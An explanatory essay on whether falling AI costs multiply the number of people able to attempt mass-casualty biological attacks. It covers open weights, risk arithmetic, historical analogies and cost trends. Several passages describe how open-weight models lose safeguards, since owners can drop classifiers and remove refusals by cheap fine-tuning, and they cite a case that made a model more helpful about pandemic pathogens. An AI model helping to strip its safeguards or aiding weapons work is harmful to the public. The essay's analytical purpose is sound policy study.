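# How falling AI costs could multiply the number of people able to attempt mass-casualty attacks

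## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), misuse means harm that people cause on purpose with AI systems, as opposed to harm from a system that malfunctions or pursues its own goals. One of the most serious forms is the mass-casualty attack, in which a person or small group kills thousands or even millions of people, most plausibly with a biological weapon. Such attacks are very rare, partly because they require expert knowledge that few people have. Some researchers and company leaders fear that AI will give that knowledge to more people every year, because the price of any given AI capability keeps falling.

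The argument starts from how AI spreads. A handful of companies build the most capable models. Some time later a cheaper model can do the same things, and later still, so can a model that runs on a home computer or one rented by the hour. If those things include giving real help with mass killing, then each fall in price enlarges the capable population, meaning everyone who could carry out such an attack if they tried. Nearly all of those people would never try, but a large enough group would include someone who would, and a single success would be a catastrophe.

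Spelled out, the argument rests on six premises, each of which raises a question that evidence can help to settle.

| | Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cost of training or running a model at a fixed level of performance falls quickly. | How fast does the cost of a given AI capability fall? |
| 2 | Within a few years the capability reaches hardware outside any company's control. | When can a private person run a model that was recently at the frontier? |
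| 3 | The capability enables people to attack who could not have done so before. | Does access to AI enable untrained people to make biological weapons? |
| 4 | A small share of those people want to. | How many people would try, and do newcomers differ from experts? |
| 5 | One success is enough, so safety depends on the least restrained capable person. | How does one success out of many capable people turn into a rising risk? How much do published risk estimates rise when more people become capable? |
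| 6 | Defences do not keep up. | Can defences improve before dangerous capabilities spread? |

If all six assumptions hold, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack rises as AI gets cheaper, even if nobody becomes more violent and no AI system malfunctions.

The conclusion can hold even if some of the premises are weak. If prices fell more slowly, or capable models took longer to reach private hardware, the danger would only come later. Partial defences would lower the share of attempts that succeed, but the number of possible attackers would keep growing. However cheap models became, though, the argument would fail if they gave untrained people no real help with a weapon, or if none of the newly capable people wanted to kill on that scale. Experts dispute both the practical help and the motive. Most of the biosecurity specialists interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be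 about AI biorisk?* (2026) worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. If they are right, AI might do more to help a disgruntled virologist succeed than to create new attackers, and the number of possible attackers would matter less than the argument supposes.

### How a model gets out of its developer's hands

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets their values. A program repeatedly has the model predict the next word in a huge body of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question. The numbers stay fixed,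 and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. Anyone who obtains the file therefore pays only for inference, not for training.

The leading American AI companies keep the files of their best models on their own servers, so every user's request passes through the company's machines. Staff can look for dangerous patterns, close accounts or take a model offline. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to refuse help with weapons of mass destruction. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of these classifiers at close to 5% of all inference spending for some models.

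None of those controls lasts with an open-weight model. The developer publishes the file, and anyone can download, copy and run it without the developer's involvement. A copy can run offline, so it can be used without any record reaching the developer. Its owner can leave out the classifier. Removing trained refusals is only slightly harder, and is usually done by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model and made it far more helpful about pandemic pathogens. A developer who regrets a release can't take it back, because deleting the original doesn't affect the copies.

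A model's capabilities can spread even if its developer doesn't publish the weights. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. A rival can also reproduce a capability without the original weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a closed model, within months, and made its own model free to download. Lawfare pointed out that the abilities in that case were general reasoning skills and posed little specific risk. In cybersecurity, the lag between a closed frontier model and its open-weight equivalent is a few months, according to a UK AI Security Institute study described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*.

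None of this makes open weights bad in general. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposed a ban on open-weight models as a category. He added that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and that nobody can withdraw them after release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial stake here, though he denies that protecting its business is the aim. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers share capable models under suitable conditions and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse.

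### Cheap destruction before AI

The fear predates today's AI models. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could let individuals cause mass destruction, because these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require rare raw materials or large facilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated the worry more precisely.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) starts from the lucky fact that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He follows the consequences from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without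 telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, expelled students speculate about the reason, and some guess right. Once cities start to burn, the authorities try to confiscate glass and batteries, which are everywhere. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under strict surveillance.

Bostrom draws a general hypothesis from this story. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means roughly the present state of affairs, in which police cannot reliably stop a determined individual, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even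 if doing so badly harmed them. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

The most useful part for the AI argument is a pair of imagined cases. In the first, five semi-skilled people working for a year can build a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks civilisation might well survive this, since most cities would probably escape. In the second, the same team can use the year to make a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. He expects civilisation to fall within a few years in that case. The premise that one success is enough comes from this difference in how many people a single attack can kill, so it applies to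 weapons that spread by themselves. A world with many attackers can still absorb some losses from weapons that destroy only what they hit.

In the same essay, Bostrom treats the premise about motive as a plausible assumption. He reasons that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause such destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough group will contain people who do. His main remedies are far stronger policing and global governance, and he sees limited promise in holding back technology or changing people's motives. The astronomer Milan Ćirković disagrees on both counts, and proposes mapping in advance where dangerous technologies lie and using deradicalisation to shrink the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people who want to cause such destruction.

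### What falling prices did to cryptography

In Bostrom's story a dangerous idea spreads as people discover it, but access to a frontier model's abilities is limited by price. The history of cryptography, the science of secret codes, shows how a falling price can weaken a government monopoly. Until the 1970s serious cryptography required special machines or mainframe computers, and intelligence agencies had the field largely to themselves. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a method that lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. British government mathematicians had found an equivalent method several years earlier and kept it secret.

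Ordinary people could make little use of RSA when it was first published, because personal computers were too slow. By the early 1990s they were fast enough. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, which soon spread to other countries over the internet despite American export controls that classed strong encryption as a munition. By 2000 the US government had relaxed most of those controls.

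An AI model is like an encryption program in that it is expensive to create, costs almost nothing to copy, and gets easier to run as computers improve. But a competent programmer could write RSA from a published description, whereas nobody can work out a model's weights from a research paper. A capability therefore spreads only when somebody releases the weights, steals them or pays for the training again. Falling costs make retraining easier, and each additional organisation that trains such a model might publish it or have it stolen.

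The larger difference is in the outcome. Encryption mainly protects people, so when governments lost control of it, the public gained privacy and secure banking. If the same decades of cheap computing had favoured code-breaking instead, the loss of control would have been a disaster. The premise about defences depends on whether AI in biology turns out to be more like encryption or more like code-breaking.

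Cheap expertise also helps more with some weapons than with others. It does little for someone who wants a nuclear bomb but has no enriched uranium. Biology gets most of the attention because, as Amodei argues, biological materials have become easier to obtain and the remaining barrier is largely skill.

### Why obedient models do not remove the risk

Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, applies Bostrom's hypothesis to AI. He defines artificial superintelligence as systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world, and asks whether they might discover a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and easy to make that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. His version is more extreme than Bostrom's, which also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult to make. Nobody knows of such a recipe, but his candidates include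 an engineered virus that combines the worst traits of several natural ones, and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal kind, so immune systems might fail to recognise them.

Nielsen uses the example of fire to answer the many people who find it hard to believe that anything cheap could do so much damage. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause millions or billions of dollars of damage, even though societies have spent millennia learning to contain it. He cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9% of national output. The example shows that tiny causes can have huge effects. It also shows that a society can live with a cheap means of destruction, though at considerable expense, and it leaves open whether anything far worse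 than fire is equally cheap.

He concedes that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, but expects cheap ones to follow if expensive ones are possible at all. The argument about falling costs would work even with a model well short of superintelligence, provided the model gave expert help with one sufficiently deadly weapon.

Nielsen's main contribution is the argument that making AI systems obedient can also make them more useful to attackers. Much AI safety research is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it is motivated by the fear that a powerful system could escape human control. If this work succeeded completely, every model would reliably do what the person in charge of it wanted, and the person in charge of a downloaded copy is whoever runs it. A model that deceived its user or lost track of its task would be poorly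 suited to a long project to make either a pathogen or a vaccine, so making it dependable helps with both.

Today's commercial models refuse many dangerous requests because their developers trained them to put the developer's rules above the user's wishes. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further to follow different rules. For the same reason, Nielsen calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation", because militaries, intelligence agencies and criminals can all adapt the techniques behind a well-behaved consumer product to their own ends. A way to build refusals that survive tampering would considerably weaken this step of the argument. Anthropic's July statement mentions early research on making open-weight models safer but doesn't present the problem as solved.

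Nielsen also argues that alignment work has probably raised the danger. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race towards superintelligence. That may be true, but one product is weak evidence for a general rule, and the argument about cheap models does not depend on it. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if a single superintelligence came to dominate everything else, what mattered would be whether it was aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that the market already pays for. In Byrnes's scenario, private copies of models might matter little anyway, because whoever controlled the dominant system could presumably suppress them.

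Amodei's discussion of destructive misuse starts from the same supposition, that AI systems do what people want, and asks what happens when anybody can rent one. He describes a model guiding a person of average ability through making a biological weapon over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone with a faulty computer. This would give an expert's ability to someone who has a motive to kill but could never have become an expert. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as this becomes possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years, because a motive to kill as many as possible "only has to materialize once".

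Even so, Amodei worries more, and probably much more, about governments and other established powers using obedient AI to seize or keep control than about individuals using it for mass murder. Making AI obedient would solve neither problem, and which of them is the main one depends on how much one trusts states.

These writers differ in their remedies as well as their diagnoses. Nielsen wants stronger institutions and defences outside the AI companies, and distrusts safety work that makes the companies more central. Amodei begins with the companies' own guardrails and classifiers, then calls for transparency laws, narrower rules on biological weapons and better protection against disease. The guardrails and classifiers work only on models that a company hosts, so they are of little use once an equivalent model runs on private hardware. In the July statement from Anthropic, he proposed that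 every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should pass mandatory safety tests before release, and acknowledged that the tests would have to be global, with China taking part. Such tests could catch a dangerous open-weight model while its developer still held the only copy, but would not cover a model that somebody had stolen or trained in private.

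## How does one success out of many capable people turn into a rising risk?

The fear that someone in a large enough group will attack comes down to three numbers. N is the size of the capable population. The attempt rate, m, is the share of those people who try in a given year, and the success rate, s, is the share of attempts that cause mass casualties. Multiplying them gives λ (the Greek letter lambda), the number of successful attacks to expect in a year:

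λ = N × m × s

An expected number is not yet a probability. If λ is 0.5, attacks succeed about once every two years on average, but some years have two and most have none. The easiest way to find the probability of at least one is to work out the chance of none. Each person succeeds in a given year with probability ms, so the chance that a particular person does not succeed, usually because they never try, is 1 − ms. If nobody's actions affect anybody else's, the chance that none of the N people succeeds is (1 − ms)^N. When ms is tiny, that is almost exactly e^(−λ), where e is a constant of about 2.718. So:

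chance of at least one successful attack in a year = 1 − e^(−λ)

While λ is small, the chance of at least one success is almost equal to λ, so doubling N almost doubles the risk. A λ of 0.01 gives a 1.0% chance, and a λ of 0.02 gives 2.0%. The curve flattens as λ grows, because extra attackers add little to the chance once a success is likely. The chance is 63% when λ is 1, 86% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. The expected number of successful attacks still rises in proportion to N, which matters if society can survive one attack but not several.

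### What happens as N grows

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people could carry out a certain attack, one in a million of them tries each year, and 10% of attempts succeed. Then λ is 100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the chance of a successful attack is about 1% a year. The table shows how quickly that risk could change over five years under three assumptions about N, with m and s fixed.

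| | N stays at 100,000 | N doubles yearly, up to 400,000 | N doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in year 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Chance in year 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Chance in year 3 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Chance in year 4 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Chance in year 5 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| Chance of at least one success in five years | 4.9% | 13.9% | 26.7% |

The bottom row comes from adding up the yearly values of λ and putting the total into the formula. The total is 0.05 if N stays fixed and 0.31 (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16) if N doubles each year. More than half of the 0.31 comes from the final year, so someone who saw no successful attacks in the first three years would have learned very little about the risk in the fifth.

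N can't keep doubling forever. Starting from 100,000, it would exceed the world's population in about 17 years, and growth would presumably stop well before that, since most people will never have the money, workspace or patience. But a ceiling on N would only stop the yearly risk from rising; it wouldn't lower it. In the middle column, the risk would stay at 3.9% a year, four times the original level, and the chance of an attack over another ten years would be about 33%.

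A large number of capable people doesn't guarantee that any of them will attempt an attack. If one capable person in a billion tried each year, instead of one in a million, the five-year risk with N doubling would be about 0.03% instead of 27%. N can't exceed the number of people alive, so a small enough m keeps the risk low however far the price of AI falls.

### The weakest link and the best shot

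Economists have studied the same structure in public goods, which a whole community shares, such as flood defences. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of such a good isn't always the sum of people's contributions. He imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke along their own shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone gets only as much protection as the least diligent builder provides. He called this the weakest-link case. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the original paper, gives the amount of the good that everyone enjoys as the minimum of the individual contributions.

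In the opposite case, called best shot, only the largest contribution counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city behind several separate walls, where only the highest wall matters.

Society's safety from a catastrophic weapon is a weakest-link good, because a million capable people's restraint can't make up for one person's lack of it. For the attackers it is a best-shot contest, because a single success is just as deadly however many other attempts fail. Chowdhury et al. (2016) analyse contests of this kind, using the example of a price-fixing cartel. How well the cartel hides depends on its least careful firm, while the authorities need only one good investigation.

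Varian, writing about the reliability of computer systems, also found that when people differ from one another, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because each newcomer might be worse than everyone already there. This is the same argument as the one about N, except that the λ formula also includes how likely a newcomer is to be bad enough.

Hirshleifer's conclusion was fairly hopeful, but neither it nor Varian's result applies to mass murder, because a person who wants to kill thousands of others doesn't value the safety that their restraint would protect. On Anarchia, anyone who skimps on their dyke floods their own house too, so people have a good reason to do their share. In Varian's version, if everybody has the same costs and benefits, voluntary effort reaches the level that is best for society no matter how many people there are.

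An objection by Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, gives a different reason to doubt the comparison. A nervous islander could pay more to build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side facing their neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour did. People can sometimes protect themselves from a weapon in a similar way. If an island nation closed its borders early in a pandemic, its safety would not depend entirely on the least restrained person on Earth. The weakest-link rule applies strictly only to weapons that nobody can shelter from, and more loosely to the rest.

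The rule also puts defenders at a disadvantage when there are many ways in. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win on only one. With enough fronts, the defender gains nothing from fighting, even with an advantage on each front, and sometimes gives up without trying. Varian's model of one defender and one attacker is more encouraging. The attacker gives up if the cost of protection is low relative to the defender's potential loss, compared with the attacker's costs relative to the hoped-for gain. This assumes that attackers weigh costs against gains, which is doubtful for some of the people who might attempt mass-casualty attacks.

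### Harm by people who mean well

Having many capable people is dangerous even when none of them wants to hurt anybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members each have the power to do something that affects everyone, and who all care only about the common good. Each member acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. A harmful action will therefore be taken if just one member wrongly judges it beneficial. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did so, thinking that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

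If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as for attackers, with p in place of ms. Honest mistakes are far more common than attempts at mass murder, so far fewer people are needed to create a high risk. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, which gives each person about a 16% chance of misjudging the action. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

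The two problems need different remedies. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their evidence, defer to the group, or demand a stronger case before acting alone. In their model, a person who knows that three others face the same choice should act only if the benefit looks larger than the typical error in an estimate. These remedies work because everyone wants the same outcome. Someone planning a massacre has no reason to follow a rule that protects the common good, so society must either change their mind or stop them.

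*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a general flaw in collective action that arises whatever the agents are like. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favour their principle, and argues that acting unilaterally has often been beneficial. Neither objection makes deliberate attacks less of a problem, since mass murder is not a beneficial kind of unilateral action.

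The two problems can also make each other worse. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. A company deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous AI model is in a similar position, because one release is enough to spread the capability, however many rivals hold back. In such cases a well-meaning person increases N, and the intent to do harm comes from someone else. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise warns that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice when many people have access to a powerful technology.

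### Sotos's model of how long a civilisation lasts

We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how long a society should expect to wait for its first catastrophe. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a physician serving with the California National Guard, used it to address why nobody has detected any other civilisation. He proposed that civilisations may not last long once biotechnology gives many of their members the power to end them.

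The model has two parameters. E is the number of entities, whether people, groups or states, that control a means of ending civilisation. P is each one's chance of using it in a given year. The probability that civilisation is still going after y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7 / (E × P) years, where E is this section's N and P is its m × s. In the invented example, E × P is 0.01, so the median wait is about 70 years if N never changes. If N doubles every year, the median wait is about six years. Sotos calculated that even 1% annual growth in E cuts a median lifetime of 600 years to about 190.

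To keep the model simple, Sotos assumed that the entities act independently, that E and P stay constant, and that the first use always ends civilisation. He also ignored how a near miss might change people's behaviour. He counted only those who can do everything required, from making the weapon to delivering it, so he put today's E for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. An effective defence against a weapon lowers E, because some people who could have used the weapon to end civilisation no longer can.

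In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) had no direct way to count the people capable in biotechnology, so he turned to PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Some 585,000 publications from 2008 to 2015 carried the index term "genetic techniques". They listed about 1.6 million different author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. He then varied E, the number of capable people, with P at one in a million a year. The median lifetime is 231 years when E is 3,000, 23 years when it is 30,000 and 3.8 years when it is 180,000.

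The last of these is hard to believe. With 180,000 capable people and that value of P, civilisation would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of surviving from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. Either far fewer people are capable, or P is far below one in a million, or both. Sotos had conceded in the earlier paper that the number of people actually engineering artificial organisms was certainly far smaller than the number of authors. Someone who has written several papers on genetics can't necessarily make a civilisation-ending virus. So the model is less useful for its forecasts than for showing how much the risk depends on P and the number of capable people, neither of which anyone has measured.

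The median lifetime is a poor guide for planning, because the chance of disaster reaches 1% about 70 times sooner. By his calculations, with 10,000 capable people and a P of one in ten million, the median lifetime is about 700 years, but the chance of collapse reaches 1% after only ten. With a million capable people, keeping that chance below 1% for ten years would require a P of less than one in a billion, which he thought might be impossible, "given human nature".

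He also showed that somebody three times as likely as usual to attack counts as three ordinary people, so a few extreme individuals can outweigh everyone else. He supposed that ending civilisation required a billion dollars, which 2,755 people and families had at the time. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year, civilisation's median lifetime would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% annual chance, it would be 4.2 years. The right value for m is therefore the average over all capable people, but a survey that missed a handful of them could get that average badly wrong.

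### What if attackers are not independent?

The λ formula and Sotos's model both assume that each attacker has a small chance of success that the others don't affect. But real attackers watch one another, buy from the same suppliers and face the same defences. Some of these connections raise the risk and others lower it.

Aircraft hijacking offers some of the best evidence on copycats. There were 305 hijackings worldwide between 1968 and 1972, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*, whereas no year before 1968 had seen more than ten. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes Robert Holden's analysis of American cases from that period. Each successful hijacking for transport, often to Cuba, led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful hijacking for ransom led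 to an average of two. Failed hijackings led to no detectable increase. Dugan and her colleagues studied worldwide cases over a much longer period and also found that attempts became more frequent after a cluster of successes, but not after a cluster of failures.

The evidence that mass killings are contagious is mixed. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, fitted a model in which every event temporarily raises the chance of another. They estimated that each American mass killing with firearms prompted about 0.3 more, with the effect lasting 13 days on average. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, applied a more flexible model of the same kind to four datasets and attributed between 46% and 90% of mass shootings to earlier ones, depending on the dataset.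 That range is so wide that it reflects differences in how people define a mass shooting more than it reflects contagion.

Adam Lankford of the University of Alabama and Sara Tomek compared the dates of American mass killings from 2006 to 2013 with 500 sets of random dates. They found no sign of short-term contagion, though they did not rule out a slower copycat effect. Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson of the University of Illinois found that mass killings had occurred at a steady rate for more than a decade, and that some types seemed to occur at random times. Treating attacks as independent may therefore be reasonable for some kinds of violence but inaccurate for others.

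Copycats matter less if a single success is catastrophic, because they come after the success that inspired them and so can't change the chance of the first one. They do affect how many attacks follow. If each attack prompts 0.3 more, and those prompt others at the same rate, then each original attack leads to about 1.4 attacks in total, counting itself. The danger would be greatest if the first attack taught people a method that worked, as the early ransom hijackings did. If each success prompted two more attempts, a wave would sustain itself as long as more than half of the attempts succeeded.

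### Shared suppliers and shared defences

Attackers may also succeed or fail together because they all face the same obstacle, such as a vaccine or the need for an ingredient that only a few companies sell. In the invented example, each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success. Suppose instead that a single barrier has a 90% chance of stopping every attempt for the whole five years and a 10% chance of stopping none. The average success rate is still 10%, and with N doubling every year, the expected number of successes is still 0.31. But the chance of at least one success drops from 27% to just under 10%, because nine times out of ten nobody can succeed, however many try. In the remaining case, about three attempts succeed on average.

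A shared barrier thus makes catastrophe less likely but worse when it happens. If attempts are independent, adding attackers pushes the risk towards 100%, but here it can't push the risk past 10% unless the barrier weakens. If somebody published a way round the barrier, every would-be attacker would benefit at once.

Shared uncertainty about P has the same effect on the arithmetic. If P may be high or low for everybody together, whether because of a common defence or because researchers don't know its value, averaging over those possibilities raises the chance of survival. Sotos argued that letting P vary around its average could only shorten a civilisation's expected survival, so that his figures were a best case. That holds for differences between individuals, such as the billionaire with the 15% chance, but not when P varies for everybody together. His most dramatic result, that only one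 civilisation in 10^24 would survive for 80 median lifetimes, depends on every civilisation having the same E and P.

### Learning after an attack

Societies also respond to attacks. In 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers and their hand luggage, and the wave of hijackings ended. According to Dugan and colleagues, Landes estimated in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that there would have been 41 to 67 more American hijackings from 1973 to 1976 if screening had not been introduced and the odds of arrest had stayed at their 1972 level. There were 11 hijackings in that period.

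When Dugan and her colleagues separated hijackers by motive, they found that the security measures reduced attempts by ordinary hijackers but had no significant effect on attempts by terrorists. Hijackings also became rarer without becoming less deadly. Our World in Data counts 11 in 2001, a low number by past standards, yet the four on 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people. Because the formula for λ counts attacks rather than deaths, λ can fall while deaths rise.

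After the September 11 attacks, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, airports tightened their checks, and hijackings almost disappeared. A society can learn from an attack in this way only if it survives. To defend against a weapon that could end civilisation on first use, it would have to learn from failed attempts, smaller attacks and natural epidemics instead.

### When more capable people add no risk

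λ is a product, so it stays the same if N doubles while s halves. In the invented example, the five-year risk would stay at 4.9% if the success rate halved every year as N doubled. Flying is a real example. The Society Pages reproduces figures from the statistician Nate Silver showing that passenger deaths from hijackings, bombings and similar violence have fallen since the 1980s, although far more people now board planes and could in principle attack one. The figures leave out people killed on the ground, who made up most of the dead in 2001.

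*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to building a weapon. An attacker also needs materials and organisation, and many terrorist groups avoid indiscriminate killing because it would alienate the communities that supply their money and recruits. N should therefore count only people who have the means and the will to attack as well as the knowledge. If AI removes only the knowledge barrier, the number of people who understand how to make a weapon could grow a hundredfold while N grew much less.

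Even a real rise in N may not raise the risk proportionally, because m is an average over everyone who is capable. If none of the newcomers would ever attack, doubling N halves m and leaves the risk unchanged. If the newcomers are a tenth as likely to attack as those who were already capable, doubling N raises λ by 10%. The added risk is the number of newcomers multiplied by their own attempt rate and success rate, and they may well differ from experts in both.

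The factors can also reinforce each other. Dugan and her colleagues built their study on the idea that people are more likely to attempt a crime if they expect it to work, and the fall in ordinary hijackings after 1973 fits that idea. A tool that doubled the chance of success (s) might therefore also raise the share of capable people who make an attempt (m). If both doubled, the risk would be four times as high even if the number of capable people stayed the same. This may be why some specialists worry more about a disgruntled virologist than about novices. AI that raised existing experts' success rate from 5% to 10% would add as much risk as doubling their number.

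## How fast does the cost of a given AI capability fall?

The argument's first premise is about the fixed-capability cost, which is the cost in a given year of training or running a model that reaches a set level of performance. Estimates of how fast this cost falls range from less than twofold to about a thousandfold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

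### Training, tokens and tasks

The cost of training is what an organisation pays for the computing that produces a model of a given standard from scratch. The price per token is what a user pays to run a finished model. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and AI companies charge per million tokens. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model needs to finish it. If the price per token falls tenfold but a newer model writes five times as many tokens on the same problem, the cost of the task only halves.

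A downloaded model is already trained, so the cost of the task matters most to a would-be attacker. Training costs affect how soon there is a model to download.

### What makes AI cheaper

Cheaper chips account for a fairly small part of the fall in cost. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is growth of about 1.4 times a year.

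Better algorithms, the methods for training and running models, have contributed more to the fall in cost. Before 2017, most language models processed a sentence one word at a time, which left many of their processors idle. The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, handles the words in parallel. A later improvement, mixture of experts, uses only a small part of the model for each token, about 5% of the parameters in DeepSeek's V3.

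Researchers measure progress in algorithms by fixing a level of performance and counting the operations (single steps of arithmetic) needed to reach it in different years. The computing needed to train a model to recognise 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. That is a 2.5-fold fall each year, or about a 3.6-fold fall in cost once cheaper chips are included. Actual costs fell at a similar rate. According to Pilz and colleagues, training to that standard cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is about a 3.8-fold fall each year.

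A third source of savings is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Because the larger model must already exist, distillation lowers the cost of matching a capability but not the cost of developing it first.

Competition lowers prices too, but it doesn't change the underlying cost. A company with a unique model can charge far more than it spends on running it, until a rival appears. Once the markup is gone, competition can't push the price much lower. Researchers usually estimate this effect by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which carry little markup because any hosting company can sell them.

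### What the estimates say

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the price of running an entire benchmark, a standard set of test problems, changed over time among models with the same score. It calculates the price for each model by multiplying the model's token price by the number of tokens it used in tests by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The token prices are from between April 2024 and October 2025 and come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that tracks AI models. The estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

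The table shows how many times cheaper each benchmark became per year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column removes the effect of cheaper chips to estimate the contribution of algorithms alone.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, algorithms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
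| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

They estimate that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. The software estimate is based on so few models that it is consistent with no fall. In mathematics, the cost falls faster across all models than across open-weight ones, which suggests that shrinking markups explain a good part of the faster rate.

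The averages also combine very different rates of decline for easy and hard problems. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest scores on the science questions, but by a factor of only 1.7 among those with the lowest. New capabilities seem to get cheaper fastest just after they appear. This counts against the critics of the misuse argument, since a dangerous capability would be new when it first mattered.

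In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster, by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year at three levels of performance. They measured the price per token, which doesn't account for newer models using more tokens. Their data also began earlier, when the market was new and prices had further to fall. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their lower figures are more reliable for the cost of completing a task.

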